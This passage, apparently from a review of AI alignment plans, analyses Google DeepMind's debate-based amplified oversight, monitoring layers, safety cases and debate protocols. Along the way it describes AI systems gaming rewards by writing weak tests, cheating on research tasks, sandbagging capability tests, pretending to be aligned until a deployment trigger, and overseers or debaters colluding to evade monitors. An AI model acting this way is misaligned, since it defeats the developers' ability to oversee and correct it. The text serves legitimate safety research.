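The 2026 experiments give the objection some support. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues did not assign their agents different starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. Agents that choose the same method do not necessarily share the same blind spots, and the popular methods also dominated the published literature. But the study also relied on closely related models for its checks. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed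 the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the Petri audits. The reported rate of cheating, 39 of 1,601 methods, includes only the cases Claude recognized.

Benchmarks provide a more independent check, at least when a fixed rule determines the score. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly for this reason. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment lets errors through. Using benchmarks answers the reader's objection for work they can score, but the objection largely stands for other work.

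Debate between copies would not help with a flaw that no copy can find. Anthropic's approach has an advantage there because a good test can make the argument unnecessary. If an agent's reasons for proposing a training method contain a hidden mistake, nobody has to find it as long as the trained model does well on problems the agent never saw. Hidden mistakes still matter for claims that people cannot test in time, such as the claim that a training method will keep a much more capable successor honest. Hubinger expected the strongest evidence for such a claim to come from first trying the method on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Someone would still have to argue that the results carry over to the real system, and that argument could be long and fragile.

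## Why Google DeepMind chose debate to produce its training signal

Anthropic's automated researchers did well on problems that a program could score. When no program can score an AI system's work, training depends on human judgment, and Google DeepMind hopes to improve that judgment with debate. It explained why in the amplified oversight section of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025).

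Debate matters more to Google DeepMind's plan than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, partly because Google DeepMind relies less on handing alignment research to AI. Leike wanted oversight to work just long enough to produce an automated alignment researcher. Google DeepMind expects AI to take on more safety work, but that is not the center of its plan. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment work, has disputed the claim that every company plans to have AI do its "alignment homework". He compared using AI for research to hiring people, which gets more work done but nobody would call a safety plan. His team therefore wants oversight methods that people can use on systems more capable than themselves.

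### The feedback an ideal judge would give

Google DeepMind calls a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. A system causes harm knowingly if it could in principle predict the harm, even if it couldn't put that prediction into words. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned. A system that fakes opinion polls to win approval for a city plan is misaligned, even if it believes the plan is good for the residents.

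If misalignment depends on what the system knows, people could rule it out by knowing everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and by being right whenever they endorse one. Google DeepMind's principle of informed oversight requires both.

Amplified oversight aims at a reduced version of this. For one input and one output, people should give feedback as good as they could give if they

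1. understood all the reasons why the system produced that output, and
2. had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

A judge can fail either condition while meeting the other. A city official who doesn't know that the polls are fake lacks one of the system's reasons. An official who knows everything about a bad plan but has only one afternoon to weigh its effects on 40 neighborhoods may still approve it. Debate is supposed to help with both problems, because the opponent has a reason to mention the fake polls and the judge has to think about only one disputed point.

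Like R*, the true reward in Anthropic's notation, this ideal defines success without giving anyone a way to measure it.

In a 2024 account of its work, the Google DeepMind team explained why it uses the name "amplified oversight" for what most researchers call "scalable oversight". "Scalable" could suggest overseeing a very large number of situations, which is the job of monitoring, whereas amplified oversight is about getting a single verdict right.

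### One output at a time

Training needs someone to rate the system's individual outputs. Google DeepMind treats choosing which outputs to rate as a separate problem, because even good oversight will take too many resources to apply to everything a powerful system does.

Looking at one output at a time also limits amplified oversight to one of the two sources of misalignment that Google DeepMind names. It targets specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in its reward. The other source is goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a wrong goal that fits its training but leads it to behave badly in new situations.

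One of Google DeepMind's scenarios shows why it chose debate. Programmers review an AI system's code, and the system earns reward for each change they deploy. It learns to write weak tests that its code will pass, because the reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is specification gaming, and better-informed reviewers could stop it by rejecting those changes.

But suppose the reviewers are perfect and deploy only good code. A system whose goal is to write good code and one whose goal is to get its code deployed would then earn the same reward on every training example, so no judge, however wise, could tell them apart by evaluating those examples. The difference would show up only later, for example when developers trusted the system to deploy code without review.

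The team acknowledged in 2024 that even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough, because a system might behave in ways its overseers would never endorse when it meets unfamiliar conditions. The 2025 plan therefore adds training on a wider range of situations and a second line of defense meant to limit the damage if a system is misaligned anyway.

Google DeepMind (2025) was less careful when it announced the paper. It described its goal as systems "trained to pursue the right goals" and said it does this through amplified oversight. According to the paper, however, a system could receive the right feedback on every output and still learn the wrong goal.

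### From ratings to debate

Google DeepMind presents debate as the last in a series of methods, each making up for a weakness in the one before. Some tasks need no amplified oversight, because a person can easily demonstrate the right behavior or a program can check it.

Demonstrations take more work to produce as tasks get harder, and they don't show a model how one response compares with another. RLHF addresses both problems because people only have to compare the model's responses. Google DeepMind likens the move from demonstrations to RLHF to the move in complexity theory from P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, to NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly.

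When a response is too hard for a person to rate, the next step is to have a model critique it, as OpenAI's critics do for summaries and code. Debate is the step after that, for cases where the person can't tell whether the critique is accurate either.

Google DeepMind's main example is an AI system that has written a contract several thousand pages long. At three minutes a page, even an expert lawyer would need 150 hours to check that a 3,000-page contract does what the client wanted, and that would produce a rating for only one training example. A second AI system could instead look for a flaw and quote the few lines that contain it. A person could then quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

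The AI systems do the hard part of finding the flaw and explaining it. Google DeepMind hopes that debate will also bring out what the AI that wrote the contract knows. If that AI gives a worse answer than the best it knows, an opponent with the same knowledge can point this out and win.

The example suits debate well because a few lines are enough to show the flaw. A critic could also quote two conflicting clauses 2,000 pages apart. It would be much harder to show a judge that hundreds of clauses, each reasonable on its own, together put too much risk on the client. The critic would need an argument about the whole contract, and the judge would again have to evaluate something long.

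### The person in the judge's seat

Google DeepMind wants to keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that the results reflect human values, but it leaves open how they should be involved. In its experiments up to 2024, the team often used weaker language models as judges. Shah said this let the researchers work faster, and that they imagined using human judges to align a real model. He could imagine models taking over as judges, but only after much more evidence that they were good at it.

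Human raters may favor long answers or answers that agree with their own views, and a model trained on their ratings learns to produce such answers. Tired or careless raters are more likely to rely on rules of thumb such as "longer is better". Debate does not remove these biases, because it reduces a hard question to easier ones that a person must still answer. Google DeepMind suggests learning how people err and correcting their verdicts accordingly.

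AI assistance can also make people less critical. The company warned that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would make the human judge pointless. Its researchers later found some evidence of this when people checked facts with help from AI. Showing people evidence that an AI had gathered helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and judge less accurately (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). A debate also gives the judge a great deal of AI reasoning, but it includes an opponent whose role is to attack that reasoning.

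### Making a debater keep to one story

A debate follows only one path through the possible arguments, so a dishonest debater can claim that something is true on one path and false on another.

Suppose Alice has written the contract for a client. One clause makes the supplier "and its affiliates" liable for damage. Another forbids the client "and its affiliates" from buying from anyone else. If Bob objects that the liability clause covers too few companies, Alice answers that "affiliates" includes subsidiaries. If he objects that the purchasing clause restricts too many companies, she answers that "affiliates" excludes subsidiaries. The judge hears only one of these answers, and either would be a good defense if it were true.

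Google DeepMind's remedy is cross-examination, a rule it credits to Barnes and Christiano. At any point, a debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask whether a statement is true. The opponent's answer carries over into the main debate, and the judge penalizes any contradiction. The rule is practical for AI systems because researchers can ask the question to a copy of the model that has not seen the debate.

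In the example, Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice whether "affiliates" includes subsidiaries. The copy doesn't know which clause is in dispute, so it can't choose the answer that helps Alice. Let p be the probability that it says yes. If Bob has attacked the liability clause, Alice needs a yes, so he catches her with probability 1 − p. If he has attacked the purchasing clause, she needs a no, so he catches her with probability p. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so Bob can catch her at least half the time by choosing which clause to attack. An honest debater gives the same answer whichever clause is in dispute, so her copy's answer won't contradict hers.

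In theory, cross-examination also extends what perfect debaters can settle from any problem in PSPACE to any problem in NEXP. NEXP contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, too long for anyone to write out or read. But a debater that has to answer every question without knowing why the opponent is asking must give consistent answers, as if it were reading them from a single fixed solution. The judge can then test that solution by looking at a few entries.

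This rule doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If Alice doesn't know which of her 100 sub-claims is false, a fresh copy of her will defend each of them just as she does, so Bob will find no contradiction.

### Why debate and not another method

Google DeepMind wrote that it would focus its work on amplified oversight "most heavily on debate". Its two main reasons were that researchers can study the theory of debate before superhuman AI exists and that language models are now good enough for experiments.

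The theory is useful before there are superhuman debaters to test, because some ways of cheating depend on the rules of the game. Researchers can try to prove whether a dishonest debater could beat an honest one under certain rules. In this way they identified the trick of changing one's story, and they found a rule against it.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate protocol in which an honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power, and can win even against a dishonest debater that has it.

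In 2024, the team pointed out a weakness in the 2023 protocol. The honest debater's work still grows with the length of an argument that a human could judge. The team wanted it to depend instead on the length of an argument that an AI system could judge. For example, an AI system might be able to convince itself of something in 1,000 steps when an argument that people could judge would take a million. The honest debater would then have to do work on the scale of the million steps.

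Language models can now produce answers that non-experts, and sometimes experts, find hard to evaluate, so researchers can study the problem directly in experiments. But training models to debate is difficult. The debaters have to learn a game with many turns and a huge number of possible strategies, and the judge has to weigh opposing arguments, which is harder than rating a single response. Human judges reason well but have limited patience, while language models may need a lot of extra training to judge well.

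The company also explained why it preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalization. Nobody has a good theory of how to train a model to generalize as its developers want, and Google DeepMind was more hopeful about improving the verdicts than about understanding and controlling generalization well enough to rely on it. Leike had a similar preference in 2022.

Debate also has practical advantages over the other methods that build up oversight in stages. In iterated amplification, people must at first combine the answers to smaller questions themselves. In recursive reward modeling, developers must decide which simpler tasks the assistants should learn. In a debate, the opponent chooses what the judge should look at and has an incentive to choose well.

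Google DeepMind had more hope for debate than for generalization, which it said was "currently due to our belief about debate's theoretical properties". That hope could not have rested much on experiments, because the team's own 2024 tests had mostly been disappointing. The team attributed those results to models being poor judges of debates, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good.

It is unclear how much the theory justifies this hope. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the PSPACE result does not by itself show that people could supervise models that solve any problem in that class, because supervision requires more than certifying answers. Developers also need a training process that teaches a model to find correct answers, and a way to check that the trained model does so. The paper concludes that research on scalable oversight should put learning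 at its center.

A defender of the company's plan had conceded a related point in an online discussion of the 2025 paper. Theorems about debate often show that honesty is always a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. The strategies that reinforcement learning finds in practice also clearly differ from those that are best in theory. A model could therefore learn a dishonest strategy that wins just as often, or one that wins only because its training partner is not yet good at refuting it.

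Google DeepMind has stayed with debate. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar still described the 2025 paper as the best account of their team's overall vision, and said that most of the team's work on amplified oversight was going into experiments with various forms of debate. The team had not published those experiments, so outsiders could not tell whether the results supported the choice of debate.

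The team used to concentrate on methods that might work even for superintelligence, and avoided the immediate problems of Gemini, the company's main family of models. By 2026, however, it was also working on aligning current Gemini models, because it thought they were probably similar enough to the systems that would later speed up AI research.

The team has also studied a method that doesn't require better verdicts. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), training rewards each action based on whether an overseer thinks it is a good step toward the goal, rather than on what happens later. The system then has no incentive to set up a trick that brings reward several steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed it. But it can learn only long-term plans whose benefits the overseer can recognize in advance. MONA is much like Christiano's proposal to judge actions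 before anyone carries them out, and it has the same drawback.

### What the plan leaves unsolved

Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that obfuscated arguments remained an open problem, and said that researchers were still working out "if and how" they could change debate's rules to prevent them. The company has since helped develop a protocol that, as Li and colleagues note, avoids the problem for questions that split into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

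Google DeepMind also said that debate will not achieve the goal of amplified oversight if an honest debater can't efficiently answer arguments made in bad faith. This is a stricter standard than Leike applied to OpenAI's plan, since he was prepared to throw out work that nobody could verify. Google DeepMind wanted accurate feedback on outputs that people can't evaluate by themselves, and a judge that rejects every long argument gives the wrong feedback on the sound ones.

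Debate also falls short of the definition of amplified oversight. The ideal judge understands all the system's reasons, and Google DeepMind said that oversight methods should account even for reasons that nobody can put into words. But debaters can only give the judge reasons that they can express. For example, a system that has learned from the outcomes of a million contracts might recognize that a certain style of contract tends to end in court, without being able to point to anything wrong with it. Its opponent could win by demanding a reason, and training would teach the system not to share such knowledge.

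In 2024, a reader objected that people and neural networks can both have a sense that something is unlikely, and that this sense may be more accurate than any argument they could give. The reader concluded that a model that has to rely on its arguments is weaker than the same model without that restriction. The reader also thought that debate leaves it to the AI to make its own thinking understandable, and that if this were possible, researchers could simply train one AI system to explain another.

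Shah strongly agreed that knowledge without words was a problem, and said the team's theorists were thinking about how to address it. He disagreed about the simpler alternative of rewarding an AI system for explanations that people like, which he thought was much more likely to produce explanations that are persuasive but wrong. He would instead try to make neural networks explain themselves through methods like debate, in which an opponent can attack a false explanation. He said researchers had hardly tried this.

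Some flaws fall outside the plan's definition of misalignment. If a system sincerely recommends a new chemical compound and has no way of knowing that the compound is dangerous, even an ideal judge who shared all the system's reasons might approve. In Barnes and Christiano's basic case, by contrast, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so an ideal judge with the same knowledge would reject it. Google DeepMind classes the compound recommendation as a mistake. It considers severe harm much less likely to come from mistakes than from misalignment, and leaves mistakes out of the plan, though it lists the development of harmful technologies as one of two areas where they could be disastrous.

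### Would success today carry over?

In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, one commenter objected more broadly that no result from current systems could convince them that debate would keep working for AI far more capable than people. Even if experiments showed that refuting a lie is now easier than telling one, the commenter would not expect this to remain true. The commenter also thought the method was circular, since it seemed to need debaters who were already trying to find the truth.

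The paper's defender replied to the second point that debate doesn't require truthful debaters, because the rules are supposed to make honesty the best strategy for a debater whose only goal is to win. Debate does assume that the judge's goal is to find the truth, which is reasonable if the judge is human. The commenter accepted that assumption for human judges but called it wild for AI judges.

The defender did not say which experiment, if any, would show that debate works for superhuman systems. When the commenter worried that very capable systems would fool a cheap monitor, the defender replied that people can always ask what happens if a safety method fails and the system is too capable for the remaining defenses, and that a useful objection has to explain how the failure would happen. That is a fair reply to a general worry, but obfuscated arguments are one explanation of how debate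 could fail.

The two also disagreed about whether RLHF works for current models. The commenter, who described debate as RLHF with extra steps, thought that RLHF merely covers up problems, because people can still trick models into misbehaving. The defender thought that it does work. If the defender is right, RLHF mainly lacks a judge who can keep up with more capable models, which debate is meant to provide.

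Part of Google DeepMind's plan is to prepare for AI systems a few steps beyond today's, test its methods on each new generation and leave much more powerful systems for later. The company assumes that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. This approach shortens each extrapolation, but a method that has worked for one generation may still fail for the next. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that AI-driven research could make the generations follow one another very quickly.

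Shah partly agreed with the commenter in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Speaking for himself, he said the good behavior of current models was not much evidence about future ones, because people can still follow what current models are doing. His original worry was about superhuman systems whose arguments people struggle to follow. But he expected many of the underlying problems, including the difficulty of oversight, to be visible early enough for researchers to make progress on them.

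To study the problem early, researchers have to imitate a gap in ability between an AI system and its judge that does not exist yet. They can hide information from the judge, such as a text that only the debaters may read, but this does not weaken the judge's reasoning, and a superhuman system would probably also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive. Or they can use a weaker model as the judge, but it may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Google DeepMind acknowledged both drawbacks. Later experiments still depend on such substitutes. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker model rate a stronger one's answers.

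Choosing suitable tasks is also hard. Ordinary RLHF already handles easy tasks, so debate adds nothing there, and current models can't debate very hard tasks well enough for training to get started.

Shah and the reader who had raised the problem of knowledge without words also discussed how much less a judge can understand than the debaters. The reader imagined an inventor showing your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and your boss is convinced. The reader argued that you can't win without concepts such as energy and entropy, because your boss would otherwise have to test every possible machine separately.

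Shah replied that the judge of a debate doesn't need to understand the whole case. You could break your claim into parts, for example that scientists have tested the conservation of energy many times and that the tests support it. The inventor has to dispute one of these parts, and the debate continues on that part alone until it reaches something concrete, perhaps an experiment your boss can carry out. You could also cross-examine the inventor, who might admit in another context that such machines are impossible.

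The reader then asked what would happen if nobody could explain to the judge what "energy" means. Shah said he was not trying to make debate work in that case. He did not expect a gap so large that the judge could not understand the debaters' concepts even with unlimited time and explanation. He also wanted to keep the gap small by using each generation of aligned AI to help supervise the next. The reader thought such gaps already exist between people, but Shah pointed out that people arguing with each other get far less time and explanation than he had in mind.

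Small steps may not keep the gap small. Another comment in the discussion suggested that a model's way of thinking could change abruptly even while its overall ability improved gradually. A judge who had followed one generation's arguments could then be unable to follow the next generation's, even if the new models scored only slightly higher on tests.

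## The layers around debate in Google DeepMind's approach

A judge who can no longer follow the debaters will sometimes reward the wrong answer, and Google DeepMind does not expect training to prevent every such failure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it wrote that amplified oversight and robust training could be sufficient in principle, but that "in practice there will remain some holes". Its plan therefore has two lines of defense. The first, which includes debate, is meant to produce an aligned model. If the model is misaligned anyway, the second is meant to prevent severe harm through monitoring and computer security. In June 2026 the company released a further report on planning for alignment to fail, Kahn reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

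Google DeepMind thought its approach was most similar to the one Anthropic had described in 2023, but with significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. It saw OpenAI's 2022 plan as focused on automating alignment research, which it regarded as a way to speed up the work, not as the main goal. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's approaches have since become more similar, because by 2026 monitoring was also one of OpenAI's main safeguards.

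### Making scarce oversight go further

Google DeepMind expects the limited amount of resource-intensive oversight it can provide, such as debate, to produce good behavior on average but not to rule out rare failures. For example, a system might behave well throughout training and turn harmful once it sees convincing evidence that it has been deployed. The company therefore wants less resource-intensive AI overseers to replace debate most of the time, scoring outputs during training and monitoring for danger afterwards.

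In robust training, developers search for inputs on which the model might behave badly, often with help from other AI systems, and train it to behave well on them. They can prioritize inputs where the overseer is unsure or where a mistake would be serious.

Some bad behavior would be very hard to trigger this way. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it saw the prime factors of a number like RSA-2048, which developers can't produce but the model could check at once. Google DeepMind suggests changing the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors, then training it on what it does next. Developers would have to be careful not to make the model believe they want the bad behavior.

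Robust training can reduce goal misgeneralization, which debate does not address. But each new input still needs a verdict from an AI overseer or a stronger source such as debate. If debates reward obfuscated arguments, training on more inputs will teach the model to use those arguments in more situations.

The AI overseer might also be misaligned and deliberately let bad behavior through. The company could use a model from the previous generation, which it has already aligned, as the overseer. That is reasonable in the first line of defense, but the second has to work even if alignment has failed. Google DeepMind therefore suggests testing overseers with planted failures, made by slightly altering real outputs so that the overseer can't tell they are tests. To help a misaligned model, an overseer would have to ignore a given kind of misbehavior almost every time, because reporting even half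 the cases would probably be enough to train the behavior away or expose the model.

### Escalating doubtful cases

Once a system is in use, a monitor that needs few resources checks everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that need more. Google DeepMind includes amplified oversight among these more capable monitors, so debate can be used again at this stage.

Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous. A fast check flags 99 of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,100 in all. A slower, more accurate check examines only these, and sends 98 dangerous actions and 100 harmless ones to debate. The company then needs about 200 debates a day instead of a million, but the two dangerous actions that the first two checks missed never reach a debate.

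The checks that use less compute therefore need to escalate cases they can't judge reliably. Google DeepMind wants their uncertainty to be well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. If a check is 90% sure that each of 1,000 actions is safe, the more reliable method should judge roughly 900 of them safe. The company acknowledged that language models do not always report their uncertainty well. If the most reliable method is debate, even a well-calibrated check will be confident about any kind of argument that debate regularly approves by mistake.

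When a monitor raises an alarm, people can audit the incident, or the company can shut the system down, though only a very reliable alarm would justify that. The company can also substitute an action from a weaker but more trusted model, or have the system propose several actions and carry out the least suspicious one. Blocking an action without replacing it is not always safe. For example, if a monitor stops a self-driving car from steering into a wall, something else still has to steer the car.

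Google DeepMind wrote that monitoring should ideally be decorrelated from the techniques used in training, since its main purpose is to catch what training missed. Using debate for both training and monitoring goes against that advice. Debate during deployment could still expose ordinary misbehavior in situations that training didn't cover, but an obfuscated argument that got through the training debates would get through again for the same reason.

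### One flaw, followed through the plan

Suppose an AI system at Google DeepMind proposes a new way to train its successor and gives a 100-step argument that the successor will remain honest. The conclusion is false because one step is false, but neither the system nor its debate opponent can tell which one. Because the system knows the conclusion is false, Google DeepMind would count this as misalignment rather than a mistake.

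The opponent has to guess which step to attack, so the proposal survives 99 debates in 100. An AI overseer that has learned to predict debate results will approve it too. The proposal involves no forbidden action, so the monitors that use little compute are unlikely to flag it on that basis. They might escalate it because the stakes are high, but if that only leads to another debate, the result will probably be the same.

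Security measures work independently of debate. Google DeepMind would treat the system much like an employee it doesn't trust. It would run the system in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), give it access only to what its task requires, and log what it did. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to read the internet but write to only a few approved sites. These limits could stop a system that tried to escape or tamper with the training code. They can't help if people read the argument, believe it and train the successor themselves, because doing so breaks no rule.

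Google DeepMind also discusses designs that might prevent bad behavior even if nobody can detect it. One makes a system search less hard for high reward, for instance by choosing at random among the best 10% of the actions it considers. The company reasons that a system usually has to search harder to find a way of cheating than to find the intended behavior. This may not be true of obfuscated arguments, since Barnes and Christiano's recipe for them takes no special insight. The company also expected such a restriction to reduce performance too much. MONA, which rewards steps that an overseer approves in advance, would not help against an obfuscated argument that the overseer found convincing.

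Interpretability has the best chance of catching the flaw, because it might reveal that the system doesn't believe its own conclusion. Google DeepMind hopes to use interpretability to find models that only pretend to be aligned, and to check whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Within the debate itself, interpretability tools might highlight the claims that a system is least confident in, or give a debater evidence that the other side is lying. The opponent in this example could then win without finding the false step.

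Using interpretability tools in debate would make them less trustworthy for checking the finished model, because training would also reward debaters for fooling the tools. Google DeepMind recommends using different techniques for training and for final checks, so it would have to keep some of these tools out of the debates. In 2025 this choice was still hypothetical, because interpretability was not advanced enough for any of these uses.

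If the system sincerely believed the false conclusion, there would be no dishonesty to detect, and the plan would rely on ordinary precautions, such as introducing a system in stages, to deal with the mistake. Trying the new training method on a small model first might reveal the problem, if the problem also appears in small models.

A stress test could show that debate has this weakness without anyone finding the flaw in a particular argument. In a stress test, a separate team picks an assumption that a safety plan relies on and tries to show that the assumption is false. The team could train debaters to defend wrong answers to questions whose answers it already knows, and count how often they win. Google DeepMind cautions that stress tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out.

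### Do the layers fail together?

Like Bowman's bumpers, these layers help only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions that might make them fail. They judged debate vulnerable to five, including collusion between the debaters, tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to perform, and dangerous generalization from training. But debate was the only affordable technique they did not consider especially vulnerable to models that pretend to be aligned.

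Dung and Mai found nearly the opposite pattern for representation engineering, an interpretability method that finds and can alter the patterns in a model's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They thought that models pretending to be aligned might fool it, but that collusion and hard-to-evaluate tasks would not affect it. They concluded that combining it with debate would cover almost all the conditions on their list, with dangerous generalization as the main exception.

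That supports Google DeepMind's choice to invest in both debate and interpretability, but only weakly. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their view that debate can expose a deceptive model relies on formal results in which honest strategies succeed. Their seven conditions also omit arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate, and such arguments could let a deceptive model win.

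The evidence is more direct for layers built from similar AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors also become more similar as models become more capable. If the debaters, the AI overseer and the expensive monitor are all versions of one model, they will probably share some blind spots. Google DeepMind's rule of using different techniques for training and checking does not remove this problem if the same model carries out both.

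### Four kinds of safety case

Google DeepMind describes four kinds of safety case that a company could make about misalignment. In an inability case, the company uses capability tests to argue that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind expected this argument to stop working soon, and a misaligned system might deliberately do badly on the tests.

A supervision case is an argument that if the system produced a harmful output, the company would notice and prevent the harm. To test this, a team of people takes control of all the models the company doesn't trust and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. The argument has to hold even if some of the AI monitors are misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect.

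In an incentives case, the company uses the training process as evidence that the system is pursuing the intended goal. In an understanding case, it analyzes the finished model well enough to certify, without trying every input, that the model's outputs will be safe. Google DeepMind said researchers were far from being able to make an understanding case.

Debate would mainly support an incentives case, because it is meant to make honesty the strategy that training rewards. It could also contribute to a supervision case when monitors escalate to it. Google DeepMind keeps these uses separate, since good supervision during training does not show that the company would catch a harmful output later.

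Goal misgeneralization leaves a gap in the incentives case that better debates can't close. Google DeepMind would have to show that training covered the situations the system will face in use, and it said it was unclear how to do so. In 2025, it considered inability and supervision the most concrete arguments. It thought evidence about training incentives might not make a complete safety case by itself, but could reduce how much the company had to rely on other arguments.

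Debate is therefore not a guarantee in this plan, even if it works as intended. Also, not every useful safeguard makes a safety case easier to write. For example, Google DeepMind pointed out that evidence for MONA's benefits is hard to gather, because the method helps most where nobody would notice a problem.

### What a safety case built on debate would need

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute examined a more ambitious role for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI agent doing AI research inside a company, working for about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and then sending back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The main danger they considered was that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

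The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim requires what the researchers call an exploration guarantee. A model might keep a strong counterargument hidden from people by never trying it, so that training never reinforces it. The company would need evidence that the model was not doing this. The researchers did not know how to get such evidence and called this a major gap.

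The second claim requires human judgments without large systematic errors and rules for debate that obfuscated arguments can't exploit. The researchers had a new set of rules in mind, which works only if small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. They were also concerned that debaters might be unable to defend sound research judgment in explicit steps.

To support the third claim, the company would keep holding debates about the agent's work during deployment and keep training the agent on the results. An agent that had only pretended to be honest would then face the same pressure as it had in training.

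The fourth claim holds only if causing harm requires many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires at least 20 bad actions. The agent would take about one bad action per run, far too few for sabotage, even on the researchers' cautious assumption that every error does as much damage as possible. The argument also fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across several runs.

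The company would also debate each finished paper repeatedly and use it only if it passed every debate. Under ordinary debate rules, this would give some protection against a simple obfuscated argument. If the opponent picks one of 100 sub-claims at random each time, a paper with one false sub-claim has about a 37% chance of passing all 100 debates. If each sub-claim splits into 100 more, the chance rises to about 99%.

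The researchers concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques". They suggested combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behavior or studies of its internal workings. Even if all its conditions held, the argument would probably not apply to the most dangerous superhuman systems, because a few errors by such a system could do great harm.

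## Debate protocols designed since 2025 for flaws that nobody can locate

A safety case built on debate needs rules that a dishonest debater can't exploit with obfuscated arguments. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and colleagues inside and outside the company have published two new protocols designed to meet this need, one in June 2025 and one in October 2026. Both let an honest debater beat a false argument without finding its false step. In exchange, both reject some correct arguments.

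### Writing out the whole argument

In an earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check, so any false step is there for Bob to find. Bob reads the whole argument and points to a step he thinks is false, and the judge examines only that step. The protocol is called doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human verdicts, however long the argument is.

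The protocol allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she leaves one out because its method has a clear flaw. She must estimate the chance that a person would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about 75% of them agree with her.

The drawback, as Google DeepMind's team noted in 2024, is that the longer an argument must be for people to check it, the more work Alice has to do. For a piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

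In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that whenever a debate of reasonable length can settle a question, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so human time is not the obstacle. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no judge can do much better, even by choosing at random what to read. The obstacle is that a real Bob, unlike the one in these proofs, doesn't always know where the flaw is.

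### Probabilities instead of a false step

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025, Bob never has to name a false step. Alice, the prover, makes and defends a claim. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely things are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.
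2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of them is. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
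4. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on that sub-claim.
5. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Whatever Alice gains in steps 2 to 5, Bob loses.

In the simple obfuscated argument, Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true. His probabilities are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing in step 3.

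She now has to pick a sub-claim, which for simplicity is one that a person can judge directly. If she says that Bob's 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. Under the original rules, the same argument would have won her 99 debates out of 100. To gain on average now, she would have to know more than Bob about where the false sub-claim is.

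Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can prevent this in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy for giving probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does, provided she splits each claim into only a few sub-claims. In the proof, Bob's work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims, and this factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

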